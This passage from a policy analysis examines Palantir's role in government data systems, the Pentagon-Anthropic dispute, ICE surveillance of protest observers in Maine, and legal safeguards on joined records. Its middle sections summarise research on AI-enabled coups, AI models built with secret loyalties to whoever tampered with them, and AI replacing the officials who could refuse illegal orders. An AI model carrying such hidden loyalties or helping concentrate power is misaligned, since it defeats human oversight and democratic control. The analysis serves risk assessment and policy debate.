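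He is clearly right about spending. The public sector spends over £26bn a year on digital technology. Microsoft licences account for about 7% of that, while the NHS platform and the defence agreement together account for less than 1%. Microsoft also comes closer to linkage. Britain's competition authority concluded in July 2025 that Microsoft's licensing terms harmed competition in cloud services, because rivals had to pay more than Microsoft did to offer Microsoft software on their clouds. A department that depends on that software therefore has a reason to rent Microsoft's servers as well.

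McCluggage's argument is a good reason to worry about Microsoft but a less persuasive reason to stop worrying about Palantir. The recommendations on open standards, break clauses and supplier diversity would apply to both companies.

### What competition law can and cannot do

Competition (antitrust) law deals with companies that gain too much power over customers or rivals. One of its basic ideas, economies of scope, explains why a supplier might spread from ministry to ministry without any plot. Economies of scope exist when one company can serve two customers, or make two products, for less than two separate companies could.

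Suppose a secure core platform costs £20m to build and £10m to connect to each ministry. Two separate suppliers would spend £60m to serve two ministries, while a single supplier would spend £40m. Once a supplier has the first contract, it can serve the second ministry for £10m, but a newcomer would need £30m. The first supplier could therefore win with a bid of £29m and keep £19m, almost all of the £20m saved by using one supplier. A rival that has already built a platform for other customers would also need only £10m, so the best protection for a buyer is to have several experienced bidders.

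Tying means selling one product only to customers who also take another. Chicago school economists doubted that a monopolist could gain much this way, since customers will pay only so much for the pair. Michael Whinston showed in 1990 that tying can still be profitable if it keeps a rival too small to survive. Palantir has no single customer on whom to force such a pair, because the NHS doesn't buy military software and the army doesn't buy operating-theatre scheduling. A tie would be easier inside one organisation, for example if a hospital could use one popular tool only by moving all its data onto Foundry.

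The essential facilities doctrine can oblige a company to share something its rivals need and cannot reasonably duplicate. In 1912 the US Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to the railway bridges and terminals at St Louis. Software firms that want to sell to hospitals through the FDP might make a similar argument about Foundry. But Greater Manchester built its own platform, which suggests others could duplicate at least part of Foundry. European law has become somewhat more favourable to newcomers. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company may have to open a platform it designed for outside developers even if those developers could operate without it.

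Regulators have also limited how companies combine data. When Google bought Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, the European Commission approved the deal in December 2020 only after Google promised not to use European users' Fitbit health data for advertising. Google had to store the data separately for ten years, and the Commission can extend the advertising promise by up to ten more. This resembles keeping a health ministry's records separate from a security agency's, with an outside trustee to check the separation.

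In 2019 Germany's competition authority ordered Facebook, now Meta, to stop combining users' data from Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and other websites without their voluntary consent. It argued that a dominant company could impose terms that users would refuse if they had a real alternative. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a competition authority may consider breaches of data protection law in such a case, provided it cooperates with the data protection regulators. The German authority closed the case in 2024 after Meta gave users more control over combining their accounts.

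These cases show that regulators can treat combining data as a source of power even when nobody pays a higher price. But Google and Meta decided for themselves how to use people's data, whereas Palantir acts on its customers' instructions, so a decision to merge NHS and immigration records would come from the government. European competition law applies to businesses, and in the *FENIN* case of 2006 the Court of Justice held that a public body buying goods for a free health service was not acting as a business. Competition law is even less suited to stopping a state from pooling its own files.

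Defining the market is another difficulty. Competition authorities usually begin by asking which products a customer could use instead. If each tender counts as its own market, Palantir's hold on the NHS begins only after the NHS has chosen it. If the market is all data software, Palantir could win contracts from ten departments and still have a modest share. The customer is also unusually powerful, since a government can write the contract, build its own system or change the law.

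Competition authorities look mainly at price, quality, choice and innovation, and have no standard way to tell whether a supplier can get a minister to delay an audit or avoid a public quarrel. Robert Pitofsky, who later ran the US Federal Trade Commission, argued in 1979 that antitrust should consider the political effects of corporate size. Courts have not turned that idea into a test they can apply to a particular company.

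### When the customer has the stronger hand

In 2026 the Pentagon showed how much power a government can have over a supplier. Anthropic had signed a $200m contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, directed officials in January to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. On 3 March he declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later officials ordered its removal within 180 days, by early September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes this timeline from the later court opinion.

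The Pentagon's restrictions also covered defence contractors that used Claude in their work for the department, including Palantir. Palantir's Maven Smart System helps American forces analyse intelligence and choose targets, and Prior describes Claude as running at its core. Maven's contract ceiling rose to $1.3bn in 2025, and the president's budget for 2027 requested $2.3bn for Maven and a related network. Palantir was not a party to the dispute, but it faced reworking software on classified networks because of another company's contract terms.

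Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the department had used two legal powers. In late August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled one designation illegal and found that the government had retaliated against the company. Prior thought the ruling would probably spare Palantir a slow and expensive rewrite of Maven.

About a month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view that Claude presented a national security risk. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that this ruling rests on a different legal basis from Lin's, so it did not overturn hers. The panel put its decision on hold, and Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

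Anthropic's terms didn't allow the Pentagon to use its product in some ways, and the Pentagon responded to the dispute by restricting what other contractors could use. This is a much clearer example of linkage than anything Palantir is known to have done, and the customer was responsible for it. Anthropic lost access to the Pentagon, which could still turn to other models.

Palantir may come out of the dispute stronger. Shyam Sankar, its chief technology officer, told analysts that its product "allows you to switch out models". He said Palantir had brought in an Nvidia model and, within 24 hours, found five tasks on which the model beat leading competitors. If models are easy to replace and the platform is not, the platform's supplier has the better bargaining position. Five tasks that Palantir chose itself are weak evidence that Maven would work as well without Claude. Still, the Pentagon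 set a 180-day limit for removing a model, whereas the British Ministry of Defence did not invite competing bids for Palantir's platform because it considered replacing it too disruptive.

The Pentagon could in principle treat Palantir as it treated Anthropic, though doing so would disrupt its own operations more. Palantir has a strong incentive to avoid that, because it took in $809m from the US government in the second quarter of 2026, more than ten times what the NHS platform and the British defence agreement bring in over a typical quarter.

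That imbalance matters for Britain because a decision in Washington could change software that British forces use. In March 2026, peers asked the government whether Palantir had given any assurances about the action against Anthropic. Lord Coaker, a defence minister, replied that the Ministry of Defence was satisfied that "appropriate assurances are in place", but did not describe them. Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, answering for the Cabinet Office, said that each contracting authority was responsible for its own contracts.

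## How AI could turn joined data into a means of holding power

A supplier that gets better terms out of a ministry has leverage, but it does not control the state. To hold that kind of power, a small group needs many other people to carry out its orders. Two papers from 2025 explain how AI could reduce that need, and only one of them involves a deliberate plot to take power.

### Why rulers depend on other people

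Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar begin *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by pointing out that even dictators rely on others. They need soldiers to obey, officials to process orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. A general who plans to close parliament needs several colonels to agree, and a single colonel who reports the plan may be enough to stop it. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, the general would have far fewer people to persuade.

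Davidson and his co-authors think this could happen in three ways. A head of government could replace staff with AI systems that obey one person instead of the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems, so that they appear to serve an army or ministry but work for whoever tampered with them. Or a few people, perhaps at a leading AI company, could have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

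Most of this depends on AI that can replace people in government and in the use of force. Governments still send human officers to make arrests, so the argument is mainly a warning about where automation could lead.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that doesn't require anyone to want power. They argue that states, economies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. A government that needs its citizens to pay taxes, fight and staff its offices has to keep them reasonably content. As AI takes over more of this work, the government needs them less, and its responsiveness depends more on elections and laws. The changes can also reinforce each other. For example, companies that profit from automation gain influence over politicians, who then pass laws that favour more automation. The argument about governments resembles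 one that political scientists have made about oil states, whose rulers can pay an army without taxing anyone.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes the concentration of power as a "systemic" risk, meaning one that arises from many separate decisions and that no single actor intends. This fits the way British ministries came to share a supplier. But Kulveit and colleagues write about the replacement of human labour across society, of which a hospital scheduling tool is a very small part.

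Joined records matter to both arguments because anyone who wants to rule without broad cooperation has to know who is likely to resist, where they live and whom they would call. A data integration platform can bring that information together, and a language model can read it.

### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing each other's reasons. On average, they gave "power centralization" an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no extra precautions (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%). With practical, cost-effective precautions, their average estimate was 11%. Of the experts, 23.5% named it among their three greatest concerns, a larger share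 than for any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks.

The 18% covers more than the chance of a coup, because the category's full name also includes "unfair distribution of benefits". An expert who expected AI to make the rich much richer could therefore have given it a high score. Global democratic collapse would count as a catastrophe, but so would a loss of more than $100bn, which a single bad hurricane can cause.

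The experts who estimated these probabilities rated only risks within their own expertise, and people may choose to study a risk because they already find it alarming. Saeri and colleagues say their results broadly agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. This is a loose standard, since a forecast of about 2% would count as agreeing with an estimate of 18%.

One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it. That reasoning applies more to AI developers than to a company that organises other people's data. The survey is therefore good evidence that many specialists worry about AI and concentrated power, but it provides little evidence on whether Palantir's contracts add to the danger.

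### One hour of reading for each person

Some of the work that once needed a large staff is reading. Suppose a government wanted staff to spend an hour a year reading each person's file in a population of 69 million, roughly that of the United Kingdom. A full-time employee works about 1,650 hours a year, so the job would take about 42,000 people. (The Stasi had more than twice as many full-time staff in a country with a quarter of the population.) At $60,000 each, they would cost about $2.5bn a year.

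At 250 words a minute, a person can read 15,000 words in an hour. That is about 20,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. Reading that much about each of 69 million people means processing 1.38 trillion tokens, which would cost about $1.4m at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. At ten times that price, it would cost $14m, still under 1% of the cost of the human readers. At the lower price, the government could reread everybody's file every week for about $72m a year.

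ICE already automates this kind of reading on a smaller scale. Tech Policy Press describes tools that combine Palantir's technology with commercial language models to review, sort and translate the tips ICE receives, including those from the public. Sorting tips is ordinary police work, and a backlog could hide a report of a serious crime. But the same method would work on any large collection of text about people.

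The loss of the human readers may matter more than the money saved. Suppose each employee has a one in a thousand chance each year of telling a journalist about an abuse. With 42,000 readers, that means about 42 leaks a year. If 50 people could run the automated version, the chance of even one leak in a year would be about 5%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real employees influence each other, but they make concrete the argument of *AI-Enabled Coups* that an official who wants to do something illegal has fewer people to persuade or frighten when AI does the work.

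This calculation covers only the reading. The government would first need 15,000 words about each person, and most people's official files probably contain much less useful text than that. So it would also have to collect messages or other private text, which requires legal powers or a willingness to break the law.

The model would also make mistakes. Suppose that 10,000 of the 69 million people are organising opposition to the government, and that the model flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would produce 9,000 correct flags and about 690,000 false ones, so about one flag in 78 would be right. If two officers each spent four hours on every flag, the follow-up would take the equivalent of 3,400 officers working full-time for a year. This would be a very wasteful way to find the real organisers, but a government might accept the waste if it wanted people to be afraid.

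People would also resist. They could stop writing things down, use code words or meet in person, and officers could refuse to make the visits. Using AI to read records makes it much easier for a government to draw up a list of opponents, but does far less to help it arrest them. China's platform in Xinjiang still needed a huge security force to act on its alerts.

### Officials who use the records against critics

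Officials could turn a joined platform against their opponents only if its records identified people by their political activity, someone with authority wanted to use the records that way, and enough staff went along with it. Courts and legislators would also have to fail to stop it in time. A lawsuit in Maine provides evidence on some of these conditions.

In January 2026, ICE sent 24 teams to Maine for what it called Operation Catch of the Day. Some residents went out to watch and film the agents. One of them, Colleen Fagan, says an agent told her that ICE had "a nice little database" and now considered her a domestic terrorist. Another agent allegedly threatened Elinor Hilton with a watchlist and a visit to her house that night. Both accounts appear in *Hilton v Noem ECF 1 Complaint* (2026), which the legal advocacy group Protect Democracy filed on behalf of the two women. Fagan's video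 of the encounter has had more than 7 million views, according to Mother Jones (2026).

Joffe-Block (2026), in *ICE denies having a protester database*, reports that Xenia Pantos, an occupational therapist, stopped for a few minutes to watch agents from at least ten feet away. Pantos was driving a car belonging to their spouse, Carly Williams. Hours later, a man who said he was from the Department of Homeland Security called Williams. As she remembers it, he warned that people who did "that type of thing" were being added to a domestic terrorist watch list. The couple later joined the lawsuit.

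In March the couple drove back from Quebec in Pantos's car. One of the border officer's first questions was about the registration of Williams's car, although they had not brought that car. They concluded that the government had kept a record of the January encounter.

The observers say they have now confirmed this. In Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed on 2 October, they allege that the agent who rang Williams had also classified her in an investigative database, and that this record led to the border stop. They say he tried and failed to create the same kind of record for Hilton, but did create records on other observers for being "professional protestors". They want the court to order that Williams's records in two systems, ICM and TECS, be archived. TECS is a long-established system that border officers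 use for checks.

Palantir built Investigative Case Management (ICM) for ICE. The Intercept (2017) reported that the system would let agents search several large government databases at once. The ACLU calls the current version the backbone of immigration enforcement. According to Tang, the court filings allege that ICE assembled dossiers on observers. It is hard to tell how much each record contains, because the parties have filed much of the evidence under seal or with heavy redactions. The Portland Press Herald asked the court in October to make that evidence public, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Portland Press Herald fights for transparency in lawsuit challenging federal immigration surveillance* (2026).

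### The government's reply

The government denies that it keeps a list of protesters. "There is NO database of 'domestic terrorists' run by DHS," an assistant secretary told the Bangor Daily News (2026) the day after Fagan and Hilton sued. According to Mother Jones, a government lawyer told the court in March that a search of federal records had found no data on either woman. The government called the agents' threats "empty" and contrary to policy, and said the agents had acted on their own. The judge refused an emergency order because the evidence did not yet show whether the threats reflected a policy or the conduct of a few agents. The government has since moved to dismiss the case.

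The most informative reply came in an April letter to members of Congress from Todd Lyons, then the acting head of ICE. Joffe-Block reports that Lyons denied that ICE maintained "any kind of database" of US citizens protesting against it, or that DHS kept a "separate, standalone database" of people whom officers had encountered but not arrested. But he said that ICE does keep information from such encounters as an official government record, and that at protests involving alleged crimes, it collects information on people it reasonably believes were involved in those crimes or directly supporting them.

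These statements and the observers' main allegation can all be true. The search for Fagan and Hilton may have found nothing because the agent failed to create Hilton's record, while Williams was not yet part of the case. ICE can also keep protesters' names in its case files without having a protester database. If agents enter a phrase such as "professional protestors" in a searchable system, anyone with access can produce a list whenever they want one. A denial that a separate list exists therefore means much less than it did when lists were on paper.

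It is harder to establish that senior officials wanted this. The observers say that when one team reported it was leading observers away, the operation's command centre replied, "Take em home." They also say that a witness speaking for the department testified that agents may lead observers to their own homes, and that threatening them with a terrorist label could be an appropriate technique. If they describe the testimony accurately, it contradicts the government's earlier claim that the agents were breaking policy. But the observers selected this from evidence that the public mostly cannot read, and it comes from only two of the 24 teams.

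People elsewhere have made similar complaints. Common Dreams quotes a lawsuit alleging that agents in Minneapolis led observers back to their own homes so often that people called it "being driven home by ICE". NPR's *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country* (2026) reports that the campaign group Common Cause sued in September over seven members' encounters with federal officers. These are still allegations, but their number makes it less likely that a few agents in Maine invented the tactic.

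The effect on the observers is clearer. Williams and Pantos have stopped watching ICE, and Hilton and Fagan do so less often or take precautions. One phone call and one awkward stop at the border were enough to deter two people who had not been arrested or charged. A government could discourage a lot of opposition this way with few staff. Frightening observers, however, is far from enough to keep a government in office against the voters' will. Nothing in the case suggests that officials have used ICM against election candidates, judges or members of Congress.

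### Whether officials need a single vendor

The Maine case only partly supports the concern about a single vendor. If the observers are right, the information passed from an ICE agent to a border officer in the same department. It did not have to come from a hospital or a tax office, and TECS existed long before Palantir worked for ICE.

Officials can also use several suppliers. According to FOX 9's *Federal agents used facial recognition tech to compile protestor photos*, a defence lawyer in Minnesota said in a court filing that the department used Clearview AI, a face-recognition product from another company, to gather photos of a protester that went back more than a decade. An official who has a person's name, photo and number plate can search for them in three companies' products, one after another.

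Using a single vendor would save time and might make it practical to do the same to many more people. Palantir supplies ICE with both the case system that holds an agent's notes and the ELITE map, and connecting two products from one company usually costs less than connecting products from rivals. There is no public evidence that anyone has loaded observers' records into ELITE.

Combining records across domains would help officials most if they wanted to pressure a particular person. A case file might show that a journalist attends protests, while health, tax and immigration records might reveal an addiction, an unpaid bill or a relative without a visa. The Medicaid ruling gave ICE access to only basic details, and nobody has shown that the agency used them for blackmail. The main obstacle to such abuse is still the law on data sharing, but if officials changed or ignored that law, shared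 software would make the abuse quicker.

### People inside the vendor

An employee or executive of the vendor could also misuse the platform without any minister's knowledge. That person would need access to customers' data or the ability to change the software, a way to avoid detection, and a use for the result. Vendor staff sometimes have access to customers' data. NPR reported, for example, that ICE gave Palantir a Medicaid dataset that ICE was not supposed to have. There is no public evidence that anyone at Palantir has used customers' records for political ends.

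Changing what customers see could be harder to detect than copying files, which is the more obvious danger. Suppose an engineer alters a police search tool so that records about 100 of the engineer's allies never appear. Officers would still get results, and the audit trail would correctly record their searches but would not show what was missing. If inspectors checked the results for 10,000 people chosen at random from 69 million, they would have only about a 1.4% chance of including any of the 100 allies. They would do better to compare the whole database with an independent copy, or to inspect every change to the code.

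This resembles the secret loyalty that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, though it needs no advanced AI. A shared vendor could make it worse if it sent the same update to hospitals, police forces and the army. But separate instances would limit the damage, and a customer with a classified network that has no internet connection has a chance to test an update before installing it. Having more customers also means that more people might notice a problem.

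Published warnings about company insiders mostly concern companies that build the most advanced AI systems, rather than vendors that work across health, police and defence data. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that these systems will first be used inside the companies that build them. Such a company could use its best system to speed up its own research, pull further ahead of its rivals and accumulate power before outsiders noticed. Stix and colleagues limit their analysis to highly advanced systems with broad abilities, and say that small, specialised ones are in most cases less likely to pose severe risks.

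Palantir relies on other companies' general-purpose models, which its customers could also buy, so its staff lack the exclusive access to superior AI that makes the scenario so worrying. But they do sit between the models and the government's records. A disloyal employee of an AI developer could give a model a secret loyalty, and such a model can do more harm inside a platform that reaches police and military data than in a chat window. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a government can remove a model it distrusts, but it has to know that something is wrong.

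Palantir would also lose a great deal if it were caught. It took in $809m from the US government in one recent quarter, or about $3.2bn a year at that rate. Suppose an abuse would bring the company $50m, with a 10% chance that customers would find out and cancel a year's business. The expected loss would be about $320m, far more than the gain, which is a strong reason to doubt that Palantir would organise such a scheme for profit. The potential loss deters individuals less, because an employee does not bear most of the company's losses, and someone who wanted political power might accept them.

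### Governments that can no longer change course

Dependence could also grow, without anyone breaking the law, until an elected government could no longer change how the state works. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks this kind of process into steps and stresses that evidence for one step does not establish the next. The paper is about humanity as a whole, but the same steps are a useful test for one country's data platforms.

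| Step | What it would look like here | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Officials hand important work to AI systems | A platform sorts reports or suggests whom to investigate | Observed: ICE uses language models to sort tips |
| People lose real influence over the decisions | Staff accept results that they cannot explain or overrule | Some signs of too much trust in software, but people still take the final decisions |
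| There is no realistic way back | No old system, trained staff or rival supplier remains | Partly observed: some exits take years, but other customers have left |
| The loss becomes permanent | Later governments cannot reverse it either | None |

Some of the evidence for the second row comes from outside Palantir. Tech Policy Press reports that Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app that ICE uses, misidentified a woman twice during a raid, although ICE had described the app's results as a "definitive" determination of immigration status. An officer who believes the results are definitive has little reason to listen when someone says the app is wrong. DHS promises human checks on ELITE's output, but the ACLU argues that such oversight tends to lapse in practice.

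ICE's visa screening is becoming more dependent on Palantir. The agency's screening applications used to send data to a Palantir-built analytical system. Tang writes that after the move to Foundry, the applications will run inside Palantir's system. Before the move, ICE could in principle have switched off the analysis and kept the applications working. Afterwards, it would also have to move the applications to another system.

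Leaving a vendor could take longer when several ministries share it. The NHS's digital chief put a typical exit at one to three years. Suppose a new government wants to replace the same company in three ministries, each exit takes three years, and the country has enough security-cleared engineers for only one at a time. The work would take nine years, nearly two parliaments, and a later government could cancel it halfway. With enough engineers to do all three at once, it would take three years. The time needed therefore depends as much on the state's own workforce as on the vendor.

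A government that cannot replace a supplier can still govern. If it were stuck with Palantir for nine years, it could still order the company to delete records, restrict searches or close a programme, and Parliament could change the law on sharing data at any time. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people while they keep real decision rights and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Voters would lose control only if the vendor could refuse those orders, or if ministers needed the platform so much that they no longer dared to give them. No one has shown that either has happened in Britain or the United States.

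A data contract alone could not bring about the broader process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which would also require changes such as a government no longer depending on its citizens' work and taxes. But a platform could contribute by replacing the clerks and analysts who know how to do the job without it. A future minister might then find that nobody in the department could run the service or explain its decisions.

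### How quickly courts and voters can act

Courts and elections are the best reason to doubt that any of these routes would leave a small group in power. Judge Chhabria restricted what ICE could take from Medicaid, and the observers in Maine got their evidence because a court ordered the government to hand over documents and let its agents be questioned. Joined systems may even have helped the observers, since a lawsuit can bring to light an agent's note in a case management system that might have stayed hidden in a private notebook.

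But courts depend on what the government tells them. If the observers are right, the government gave the Maine judge a misleading account when an emergency order would have helped most.

Elections can remove the ministers who authorised an abuse, but only if voters hear about it and care. The people most exposed may be few or unable to vote, and if a record discourages someone from filming an arrest, voters are less likely to see what happened. The observers say that in June an agent drove to the address on Hilton's licence, with Hilton following, and stopped in front of the house. They asked for an injunction in October, more than eight months after the call to Williams.

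## What could limit the risk, and what each safeguard costs

Courts can take months to stop an abuse, so most proposed safeguards aim to prevent one. Some restrict which records the state may combine. Others make a supplier easier to replace, or limit how many parts of the state one company can serve. Each requires money or time, and a limit on combining records can occasionally lead to a death.

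### The case for joining records

By early 2000 the CIA knew that one al-Qaeda member, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had an American visa and that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The agency did not have them added to the watchlist until late August 2001, and less than three weeks later they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. In 2004 the commission that investigated the attacks urged agencies to replace a culture of "need to know" with one of "need to share".

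Ian Huntley, a school caretaker in Soham, England, murdered two ten-year-old girls in 2002. Police elsewhere in the country had received several allegations of sexual offences against him, but the check before he started the job found nothing. Michael Bichard's public inquiry called for a national police intelligence system in 2004, and the Police National Database opened seven years later.

Scattered records also delay medical care. Preet Kaur Gill told the Health and Social Care Committee that patients often don't know what has happened to their urgent referrals, and that clinicians have to search several systems or reorder patients on a spreadsheet. Dirk Peglow, who chairs the German detectives' union BDK, complained that without modern analysis his colleagues fight criminal networks as they did 20 years ago.

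These examples justify different amounts of sharing. The CIA only had to pass on two names. Huntley's case better supports a joined search, because nobody knew in advance which force held the relevant records. But the force that held them had deleted some of its intelligence, which no search could have recovered. Hospitals need to combine their own records to treat patients faster, but they don't need to combine them with police files.

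### The German test for police data analysis

Germany's highest court has set out the most detailed rules on when police may join records. Hesse was the first German state to buy Palantir's Gotham, and its police used the resulting platform, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year. Hamburg passed a law like Hesse's but had not yet used it. GFF, a civil rights group, and its allies challenged both laws.

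The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on 16 February 2023. Its summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), describes a two-part test. One part concerns how the police first obtained the data. The same authority may reuse the data for the same task and to protect the same interests. For a new purpose, the court asks whether the police could lawfully collect the data again for that purpose. Officers who tapped a phone in a murder case, for example, could not use the recordings to look for shoplifters.

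The court also treats the analysis itself as a separate intrusion, because it can produce new knowledge and come close to a full profile of a person. An analysis is more intrusive if it draws on more data, includes people who are not suspects, or uses complex methods. The risk of errors and discrimination also makes it more intrusive, as does difficulty in retracing how the software made a link. The police need a stronger reason to carry out a more intrusive analysis.

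| What the law lets the analysis do | When police may use it to prevent crime |
|---|---|
| Build extensive profiles from broad data with open-ended methods | Only to protect especially weighty interests, such as life or liberty, and only if there is an identifiable danger |
| Produce more limited insights | To prevent fairly serious crimes if there is an identifiable danger; on weaker grounds if especially weighty interests are at stake |
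| Find only what officers could realistically find by hand, or only dangerous places without personal information | Following the rules on purpose may be enough |

A danger is identifiable when facts already point to a particular kind of harm and to particular people, even if the harm is not imminent. A general hope of finding criminals in the data is not enough.

The Los Angeles police search that found a car near three copper thefts shows how the test might work. Copper theft does not threaten lives, so German police could not build extensive profiles to prevent another theft. They might still be allowed to compare three lists of number plates, since officers could do that by hand. The law would have to restrict the software to such comparisons, and the police would need a lawful basis for using the camera records.

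Neither Hesse nor Hamburg had limited the data or the methods, so the strictest standard applied and both laws failed it. The court judged what the laws allowed, so it did not matter that unlimited analysis was not yet technically possible. This approach helps protect against function creep, since a software update can add abilities that lawmakers never discussed.

The court struck down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse keep using its own until 30 September 2023 under strict conditions. Police needed specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious crime, and a reason to expect similar crimes that would endanger life or the security of the state. They had to justify each analysis in writing and leave out data from sources such as phone taps and undercover officers.

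The paperwork is cheap. If a force ran 10,000 searches a year and each explanation took half an hour, it would need about three full-time staff to write them. The greater drawback is that the police can no longer run some searches, and some of those might have prevented a crime.

### What German lawmakers did next

The ruling did not ban the software, and lawmakers responded by writing more laws to permit it. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of new state and federal legislation. Bäuerle notes that in nearly three dozen earlier decisions on police data powers, the court had also allowed the tool but demanded a better law.

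Lawmakers could make the analysis much less intrusive by choosing which databases to include. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why lawmakers have made so little use of this option. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that police already intrude seriously when they merge records on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into one permanent pool, before anyone runs a search. He considers the new laws unconstitutional because they set no time limits for keeping the pooled data.

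The court will have to rule again, because opponents have filed complaints against Hesse's rewritten law and GFF (2025) has challenged Bavaria's. In the Hesse case, the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club gave the court a statement about vague rules on methods, the difficulty of auditing the system and avoidable dependence on a supplier (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*).

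The federal government wants similar powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the federal police. At a parliamentary hearing in September 2026, the BKA's vice-president, Martina Link, praised the bills for not tying the police to particular technology. Almost all the experts from outside the police wanted changes. Köver (2026) reports in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* that Markus Löffelmann, a law professor, said the rules on data analysis still needed basic work and called such analysis probably the most powerful instrument lawmakers had had to decide on in 25 years.

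A companion bill would give prosecutors a similar power. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, criticises the bill for setting low thresholds and not requiring a judge's approval. As of 20 October, the federal powers were still only planned, according to the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026).

German police may therefore end up with wider access to joined records than before the ruling. But every new law has to meet a published test, and opponents can challenge it before the police have used it, as they did in Hamburg.

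### The American Privacy Act and the law on computer matching

The Privacy Act of 1974 bars a federal agency from disclosing a person's record to anyone, including another agency, without that person's written consent, unless one of twelve exceptions applies. The broadest exception is for a "routine use", which must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. An agency can add a new routine use by publishing a notice and allowing 30 days for comments. Another exception covers written requests for law enforcement.

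The act protects only citizens and permanent residents, which leaves out many of the people ICE looks for. It also restricts records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as the right to protest. But agencies may keep such records if they are "pertinent to" an authorised law enforcement activity, and DHS could use this exception to defend any notes on the observers in Maine.

People harmed by unlawful data sharing may get no compensation. Stanmore Cooper, a pilot, had hidden his HIV status from the aviation authorities but disclosed it when he claimed a disability benefit. Investigators found out by comparing the two agencies' records. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that he could not claim damages for distress under the Privacy Act, only for financial loss.

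In 1988 Congress added rules for computer matching, or comparing whole databases, which federal agencies had begun using against welfare fraud in 1977. The two agencies involved in a match must sign an agreement that states its purpose, legal authority and expected savings, and a board inside each federal agency must approve the agreement. It lasts up to 18 months and can be extended for one year. Before officials cut off someone's benefit, they must check the match independently and give the person a chance to contest it.

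These rules would help with the false links that record linkage produces, but they mainly cover matches about benefits, debts and federal employees. They generally don't cover comparisons meant to find immigrants' addresses, and Congress has also exempted inspectors general. Congress's audit office found in 2014 that several agencies considered the process too slow and the time limits too short, so even the existing rules leave some fraud undetected.

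Four Democratic senators introduced the Privacy Act Modernization Act in 2025, which would narrow the Privacy Act's exceptions and make it easier to sue. Extending the data-matching rules to immigration enforcement would be harder, because officials could not warn someone they intended to arrest without giving them time to leave. They could still check an address independently before acting on it.

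### Checking how officials use the records

A legal limit works only if somebody notices when officials break it. Estonia has built some of this checking into X-Road, the data exchange it has run since 2001. Agencies keep their own databases and send each other requests for particular records. The system signs and logs each request, and for many of their records, residents can see online which officials have looked at them. This requires every agency to maintain its own connection and residents to have a secure digital identity. X-Road also suits individual requests better than analysis of a whole population, which protects the public but makes the system less useful to detectives.

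Nigel Shadbolt told the Health and Social Care Committee that "it is not enough to rely on intent or goodwill" and that designers should make misuse difficult. He mentioned OpenSAFELY, a medical research system led by the doctor Ben Goldacre. Researchers write their code using dummy data. The system then runs the code on GP records where they are already stored, and the researchers receive only statistics. Anyone can read the code afterwards. This works well for studying disease but not for booking operations, because the manager booking one needs the patient's name.

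The NHS platform relies more on internal checks. Martin Wrigley told the same hearing that NHS England had stopped requiring engineers to get permission for each project before entering the area where identifiable data arrive. The National Data Guardian, who advises on patient confidentiality, raised concerns. Gill replied that the access had not changed and that NHS England had only described it wrongly in an official assessment. Ayub Bhayat said outside contractors must renew their access every three months and that a separate team within NHS England audits it. An outside auditor would cost more but would have less reason to overlook mistakes by NHS England staff.

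The software also needs checking, because a hidden change could remove people from search results. Bavaria asked the research institute Fraunhofer SIT to review the source code of its Palantir-based police system, according to euro security. A single review does not cover later updates, so the state would have to pay for another whenever the code changes. In heise online's *Palantir under pressure*, Botta argues that the state must be able to examine such a system thoroughly even when the vendor claims trade secrets.

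### Making a supplier easier to replace

Open standards and a publicly owned data model reduce the work a new supplier must repeat. The NHS already owns its canonical data model, but it has to pay specialists to update the definitions as medicine changes. Hennessy wanted the national team to concentrate on setting standards and let hospitals and regional boards develop their own tools.

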